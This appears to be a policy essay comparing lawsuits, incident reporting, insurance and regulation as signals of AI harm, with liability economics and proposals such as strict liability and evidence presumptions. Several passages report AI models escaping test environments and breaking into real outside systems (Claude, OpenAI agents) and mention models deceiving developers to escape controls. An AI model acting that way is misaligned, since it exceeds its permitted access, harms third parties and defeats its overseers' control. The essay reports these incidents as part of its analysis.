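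California's deadlines are short, but its definition of an incident is narrow. If death or injury results, developers must report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a loss of control over a model. They must report harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. They must also report a model that deceives them to escape their controls in a way that makes such an incident materially more likely.

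A teenager's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot fits none of these. SB 53 therefore misses the injuries that have reached court so far, though it covers some failures that might never lead to a lawsuit. Another California law, on companion chatbots, will fill a little of the gap by requiring operators to report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. They will not have to report how many of those users came to harm.

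Article 73 has a wider definition, under which a single death can count. The provider must report once it finds a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the incident, which is much easier to establish than what a plaintiff must prove. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and an ordinary chatbot is not usually one. Since August 2025, a separate duty has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

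All these deadlines start when the company learns of the problem, so a company that doesn't look for incidents has little to report. Drug makers found more dangers when the FDA required them to look. The public also learns less than the regulator. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and its Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027.

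### Databases and voluntary disclosure

Volunteers and editors have compiled the public AI Incident Database since 2020, mostly from news stories. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. Some of that rise may come from journalists writing more about AI.

No one knows what share of harmful incidents the database contains, but comparisons suggest that it is small. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and it has received thousands of reports, though many of those crashes were not the software's fault. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million of 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Most of them may not have been harmed by ChatGPT, and some may have been helped,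 but only OpenAI can see the conversations. One entry can also cover many victims. The database treats Robodebt as a single incident, although the government made unlawful demands of about 433,000 people.

Companies sometimes disclose their own failures. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Saini reports that OpenAI has also disclosed agents escaping test environments and attacking companies.

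The public learned of all four Anthropic incidents within six weeks, without a lawsuit. SB 53 probably did not require the reports, since nobody was injured and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The weakness of voluntary disclosure is that the company chose what to publish and investigated its own product, and a competitor with a worse record could have said nothing.

### How the signals compare

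The fastest signals depend on what a company already knows and is willing to report. A plaintiff can use discovery to demand records the company would rather keep private, but only after filing a lawsuit and surviving a motion to dismiss. Regulators can often demand records too, and could do so earlier, but someone has to analyse them, as NHTSA's handling of the GM reports showed.

| Signal | Delay | Coverage | Reliability | Power to compel evidence |
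|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Years after deployment, but often years before lawsuits | Illnesses that researchers study; poor for software faults | Low for a new hypothesis, high for a large and consistent literature | None |
| TREAD Act claims | Up to five months after the carmaker receives them | American vehicles; some carmakers have left claims out | Low for one claim, better in bulk | NHTSA can demand records |
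| Court complaints | Median of 5 years after deployment for the thirteen products | People who find a lawyer | One side's allegations | Leads to discovery if the claim survives |
| Discovery documents | Often years after filing | One company's records, often under a protective order | High on what the company knew, lower on causation | Strong |
| Insurance exclusions and prices | Can come before most claims | Whole industries; rarely a particular product | Shows uncertainty more than danger | Insurers can ask questions before selling cover |
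| Legally required incident reports | Hours to 15 days for the regulator; a year or more for the public in California | Narrow legal categories | Depends on how hard the company looks | Fines for failing to report |
| AI Incident Database | Usually soon after a news story | What journalists notice | Mixed; entries vary greatly in scale | None |
| Voluntary disclosure | Weeks or months, at the company's choice | What the company chooses to publish | Detailed, but the company judges itself | None |

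## The dispute over relying on courts for AI

Incident reports and insurance exclusions can warn people years before a judgment, but neither makes an AI company pay the people it has hurt. In the United States, people mostly rely on injury law for that. Injury law also has to do much of what a regulator does for medicines and cars, because few safety rules bind AI developers before something goes wrong. Law professors and think tanks disagree about whether it can do this.

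### Delay that changes the result

Besides objecting that courts are slow, Wilf-Townsend argues that companies spend money during a case on the assumption that they will win it. The more they have spent, the harder a judge will find it to rule against them. The total that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend on AI in 2026 would rank 25th in the world if it were a country's economy, between Sweden and Argentina. In the first three months of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion, while the docket in the New York Times case against OpenAI grew from entry 1,082 to entry 1,266.

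Wilf-Townsend therefore thinks that judges will now find it very difficult to hold that training a model on freely available web text infringes copyright. He notes that Judge Alsup imposed liability on Anthropic only for pirated copies. Wilf-Townsend hopes that training will count as fair use, so his criticism does not come from disliking the result.

The evidence for this effect is weak, since nobody knows how Alsup would have ruled before the industry grew. The ruling against Ross Intelligence fits the theory, because Ross had already shut down and no large business depended on the outcome, but two cases can't establish a pattern.

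The theory looks weaker for injury cases. American courts upheld the first asbestos verdict 94 years after mining began, and Judge Kuhl let the social media verdict stand against a company with $201 billion in revenue. If a court ruled that ChatGPT should have ended a conversation about suicide, OpenAI would have to pay damages and redesign the product, whereas a ruling against training could undermine the whole product. Familiarity may still protect a product in injury cases, since by 1961 cigarettes were so ordinary that a judge compared them to butter.

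Delay can also hold back useful technology. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of health care, where companies may sensibly avoid using an AI system if they don't know who will pay for its mistakes. Courts do sometimes act quickly. A federal judge soon blocked the Defense Department's attempt to label Anthropic a supply chain risk with a preliminary injunction, which protects one side while the case continues. But an injunction rarely helps someone who has already been injured and wants compensation.

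### Too many lawsuits or too few

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, also finds courts too slow, but blames an excess of litigation. Its *America’s Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* argues that rulings arise only from the disputes people happen to bring and pursue, so they give developers "fragmentary, delayed signals". One firm may build a model, another adapt it and a third sell it, and none can tell in advance whom a court will blame. By the time a court sets a precedent, the technology has changed, and legal bills may have put small firms out of business. The institute prefers disclosure rules that grow stricter as the stakes rise, supervised trials of new products, standards written with industry, and low-cost ways to settle common disputes.

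The institute cites asbestos and tobacco as warnings, and court judgments on both were slow to arrive. But the tobacco delay did not come from an excess of lawsuits, because few smokers could afford to sue. The institute also says that standing rules, arbitration clauses and limits on class actions increasingly keep injured people out of court, which is a reason to expect longer delays.

The institute praises Section 230 for helping American internet companies grow, but the law also kept the companies' evidence out of court. A similar shield for chatbots would probably have both effects. The institute argues more convincingly that other developers seldom learn from a lawsuit what to do next. Megan Garcia's case, for example, produced one preliminary ruling and a private settlement.

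### What a lawsuit can set off

Engstrom and Rabin reject the choice between lawsuits and regulation. They argue that a lawsuit can help bring about regulation by drawing attention to a problem and bringing out hidden documents, which turn public opinion and make it easier for politicians to act against a powerful industry. The plaintiff doesn't have to win. Rose Cipollone's family never collected its award against Liggett, but her lawyers had obtained a document that David Kessler, the head of the FDA, relied on in February 1994 when he said that cigarette makers controlled nicotine levels to satisfy addiction. In 1996 the FDA claimed the power to regulate cigarettes, citing three decades of internal documents, many of them from lawsuits. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2000, and Congress granted the power in 2009.

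The companies' reputations collapsed over the same years. Philip Morris was the second most admired corporation in America in a 1990 Fortune survey, but had the worst reputation of any company in a 1999 survey reported by the Wall Street Journal.

A smaller example from the opioid litigation shows the process more clearly. The drug distributor McKesson stopped sending controlled drugs to the Tug Valley Pharmacy in West Virginia after one of its managers read a brief in a lawsuit against the pharmacy. The brief quoted the owner's testimony that the pharmacy filled more than 150 prescriptions a day from one pain clinic. The pharmacy closed soon afterward.

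Engstrom and Rabin call their conclusions tentative, because regulation and public opinion may have been changing regardless of litigation. Some towns restricted smoking because of research on second-hand smoke, with no obvious help from lawsuits. Litigation can also backfire, as when suits against gun makers provoked a legislative backlash.

Given how long the lawsuits took, the catalyst helped smokers less than it might seem. Kessler spoke 40 years after Ira Lowe filed the first smoker's suit and 11 years after Cipollone sued. The first verdict for a smoker that eventually survived appeal came two years after Kessler spoke, and the first final judgment in a smoker's favor came seven years after.

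Lawmakers have moved sooner on AI. Garcia sued in October 2024, and in 2025 California passed a law that lets people injured by companion chatbots sue. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan describes the law as one of several bills and statutes aimed mostly at harms such as chatbot-induced suicide.

Companies have also begun to change their products. According to Bloomberg Law's *Major Tech Verdicts Serve to Check Industry as Regulation Stalls* (2026), the gaming platform Roblox agreed with Nevada in April 2026 to verify the age of every user, four months after dozens of suits against it were grouped in federal court. Snap, which had settled before the first addiction trial, announced new parental controls in June. The timing doesn't prove that lawsuits caused these changes, since the companies may already have planned them.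 Emails from the social media cases have also featured in legislative hearings.

### Expecting to be sued

A company doesn't have to lose a case, or even face one, before it changes its behaviour. If it expects to pay for the harm it causes, it has a reason to buy safeguards now. This is the best answer to the complaint that judgments come late, and the economist Steven Shavell worked out its limits. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, imagines a company that spends x on care. More care lowers p(x), the probability of an accident that does harm h. Society does best when the company minimises x + p(x)h. The company actually minimises

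x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where q is the probability that someone sues after an accident, and y is everything the company owns. It ignores harm that nobody sues over, and harm beyond what it can pay.

Suppose a safeguard costs $4 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. It prevents $10 million of expected harm, so a company that is sure to be sued and able to pay will buy it. If victims sue only one time in three, the company's expected saving falls to $3.3 million, which is less than the safeguard costs, so it won't buy it. A company that is sure to be sued but owns only $300 million won't buy it either, because its expected saving is only $3 million.

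The model leaves out delay. If a company discounts future money at 10% a year, dividing by 1.1 for each year of waiting, $10 million due in ten years is worth $3.9 million today, and the safeguard is no longer worth buying. At seven years, roughly the median wait from a first lawsuit to a first liability finding, the same $10 million is worth $5.1 million, and the company still buys the safeguard. Delay therefore weakens deterrence over several years and nearly eliminates it over several decades. Courts can reduce this effect by adding interest to awards.

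A company's expected liability also depends on whether other companies have lost in court. Cigarette makers had won for decades and had little reason to expect to lose. The 2026 verdicts against Meta have probably changed what chatbot makers expect to pay, though nobody can measure by how much. Companies also misjudge what a danger will cost them. GM decided that fixing its ignition switch was not worth the cost, and later forfeited $900 million. Shavell extends the model to show that a company that underestimates a danger takes even less care.

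Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four factors in choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. AI developers know much more about their models than officials do, which favours liability. Regulation has the advantage when harm is thinly spread, hard to trace or enormous.

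In his model, it is usually best to combine regulation and lawsuits. A regulator sets a minimum standard, and the threat of lawsuits pushes the riskier companies above it. The weaker that threat, the closer the minimum should be to what a regulator would choose if there were no lawsuits. If slow courts weaken the threat, they are a reason for stricter rules in advance.

### Harms too large to pay for

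Gabriel Weil, another law professor, wants to strengthen the threat of lawsuits. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI with blasting dynamite or keeping a tiger. The law calls some such activities "abnormally dangerous" and requires those who carry them out to pay for resulting injuries, however careful they were. In a talk summarized in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil also proposes insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for risks that no insurer would cover.

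Weil proposes punitive damages because a court could not collect compensation for a catastrophe that bankrupted the developer. It could collect after a smaller accident, so the developer would pay then for the larger risk it had taken. Suppose a certain kind of failure causes one $1 trillion catastrophe for every 100 accidents costing $50 million each. Courts would have to add $10 billion to the damages for each accident to make the developer bear the whole risk.

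Nobody knows the ratio of accidents to catastrophes, so a jury would have to guess it. An award of $10 billion would also be 200 times the compensation, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The scheme also depends on smaller accidents coming first, because if the first serious failure is the catastrophe, there is nothing earlier to punish. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, discusses how common such "warning shots" will be.

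Lawmakers could adopt strict liability without waiting for judges. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, that would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable when those models cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability works badly at this scale. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% chance of disaster, but a disaster from the more profitable one would do $5 trillion of damage instead of $1 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, a company that took more care might persuade a jury to clear it, so it still has some financial reason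 to be careful.

Ramakrishnan also worries that strict liability might lead developers to disable useful capabilities, such as finding flaws in software, which helps defenders as well as attackers. Weil would address this by subsidising beneficial AI. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would leave a developer with the same incentive to remove the particular capability that could get it sued.

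Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about what negligence law covers. Weil argues that a developer is negligent only if it skipped a reasonable precaution, so the law does not cover harm from model behavior that current science could not predict or prevent. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court said in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

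Weil also worries about causation, because a plaintiff must show that more testing would have prevented the injury. Ramakrishnan points out that judges often relax this rule when proof is nearly impossible, as California judges did for DES. But Texas judges overturned two Vioxx verdicts because the families had not proved causation.

Ramakrishnan still doesn't want to rely on lawsuits, for reasons that apply under any liability rule. One is that a company that expects to be ruined after a disaster has little more to lose, so it may gamble on something riskier that could earn enough to save it. If a case takes seven years, the company has that long to gamble before the judgment.

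Liability also discourages companies from looking for danger, because a lawyer can use their test results to show that they knew about it. It can even favour the riskier choice of letting anyone download a model. Victims may then never be able to prove which model was involved, whereas a developer's logs may show that an attacker used a model running on its own servers. In 2024 Ramakrishnan wrote in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. By 2026, with dangerous capabilities emerging, he wanted regulators or independent experts to check developers before harm occurs.

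### Which AI failures a court could reveal

Shavell points out that those who cause harm may not be sued, or may be unable to pay for it. These two weaknesses of liability help distinguish AI failures that a court could expose from those it could not.

| Failure | Would anyone sue? | Could the company pay? | Likeliest early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| An identifiable victim with records | Often | Usually | The complaint |
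| Small losses spread over many people | Rarely, unless they can sue as a group | Usually | Someone analysing the totals |
| A near miss with no victim | Hardly ever | There is no damage to pay for | The company's own report |
| A catastrophe | Probably, if the courts still work | No | Earlier, smaller failures, if there are any |

Nearly all the chatbot injury cases so far have an identifiable victim and a written record. Courts can handle such cases, though arbitration or settlement may keep the result private. The large number of these cases reflects which failures lawyers can bring to court, so it is weak evidence of which failures are most common.

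Suppose a company's chatbot wrongly refuses a $20 refund to each of 10 million customers. Together they lose $200 million, but no lawyer will sue over $20. A group lawsuit solves this if the same error affected everyone, as Robodebt's income averaging did. If the chatbot told each customer something different, a judge may decide that every conversation needs its own hearing.

Some harms can be detected only across many cases. If a hiring system rejects slightly too many applicants from one ethnic group, statistics can reveal the pattern, but perhaps no single applicant can prove that they would have got the job. Negligence law also rarely compensates people who lose only money. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. Under existing negligence rules, the customer may have no claim against anyone.

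Near misses are even harder to take to court. Ramakrishnan explains that tort law offers no remedy for access to a database that does no damage, even if the owner spends heavily on investigating it. The companies whose systems Claude models broke into in 2026 may therefore have no tort claim. Product liability doesn't apply when a model escapes during internal testing, because nobody has sold it. In 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked into another company's database.

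A judgment that follows a catastrophe comes too late to serve as a warning. Even the quickest liability finding among the thirteen products took 3.4 years. Courts can help only by deterring companies beforehand, and that deterrent is weak when the damage would be many times what the company owns. The groups behind the November 2026 suit to halt new models are seeking a ruling before a disaster, but they must show standing to get one.

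### Ways to shorten the lag

Wilf-Townsend wants judges to move faster and to think harder about whether more fact-finding is worth the wait. At the federal median pace, the Raines' suit would reach a jury around September 2028, about 18 months later than the March 2027 date it would have at the pace of eastern Virginia's federal court.

Faster courts would have mattered less for Instagram, because most of the wait came before the first suits. Deciding cases quickly can also do harm if the science is unfinished, as it was when juries blamed silicone implants for illnesses. An early appeal on a legal question, such as whether a chatbot is a product, would settle that question for every later case but delay the plaintiff who raised it.

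Another approach is to change what the injured person has to prove. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products marketed after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of fault. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a judge can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes a defect or a causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court presumes it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

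These presumptions are nearly the opposite of the one English courts applied to Horizon, but they would not have helped subpostmasters on trial, because the Directive governs compensation, not prosecutions. It applies to death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data, but not to purely financial loss, so it would not cover the $20 refunds or Robodebt's false debts. Models already on the market remain under the old law unless the maker changes them substantially. The Directive also requires governments to publish final appeal judgments online, which should make them easier to find.

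Ramakrishnan proposes something similar for American negligence law. If a model does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, such as urging a user to commit suicide, the jury could infer without further proof that the developer was careless. This would help plaintiffs who can't find an expert, since many specialists used to work for the AI companies or rely on them for access to models. But plaintiffs who don't have to prove carelessness have less reason to look for internal documents, so a faster judgment might reveal less. Ramakrishnan expects the prospect of punitive damages to keep them looking. The Raines already allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week.

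Limits on secrecy could make evidence public sooner, though they would not speed up judgments. West Virginia's OxyContin records stayed sealed for 12 years after the state settled. In the later opioid cases, Judge Polster wanted to keep a federal database of pill shipments under a protective order, but news organisations won access on appeal in 2019. Since 1990, Florida has barred court orders that conceal a public hazard. Settlements can also require openness, and Engstrom and Rabin consider the transparency terms of the 1998 tobacco settlement one of its successes.

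Independent auditors can investigate without a victim, so they could find near misses that a court never will. Ramakrishnan suggests making developers pay extra damages if they harm someone without having hired credible outside investigators. After a catastrophe, their directors would also be personally liable. This would partly offset developers' incentive not to look for problems. But the leading outside testers depend on developers' voluntary cooperation, so they have a strong reason not to offend developers.

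Wilf-Townsend also suggests safe harbours, which protect a company from liability if it meets a set standard. Developers would know what they had to do to be protected, but the standard could go out of date and still protect any company that met it, much as the warning label protected cigarette makers.

### Whether states can keep their own rules

Most of these American proposals depend on the states, because injury law is mainly state law, which Congress can preempt. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters of the ban, such as Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, argued that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and hurt small developers most. Weil (2025) replied in *The case for AI liability* that the ban would remove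 accountability as it was beginning to develop.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also asked advisers to draft a national law that would override state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, except those on child safety. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself.

Bills in Congress have taken different approaches. The AI LEAD Act, from a Democratic and a Republican senator, would create a federal right to sue AI developers. The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would combine preemption with a federal duty to "prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users", which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce. In November 2026, families and states (ten by then) were still suing OpenAI in state courts.

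The wording of any preemption law will matter a great deal. It took until 1992 for the Supreme Court to settle which suits the cigarette labelling law had blocked.
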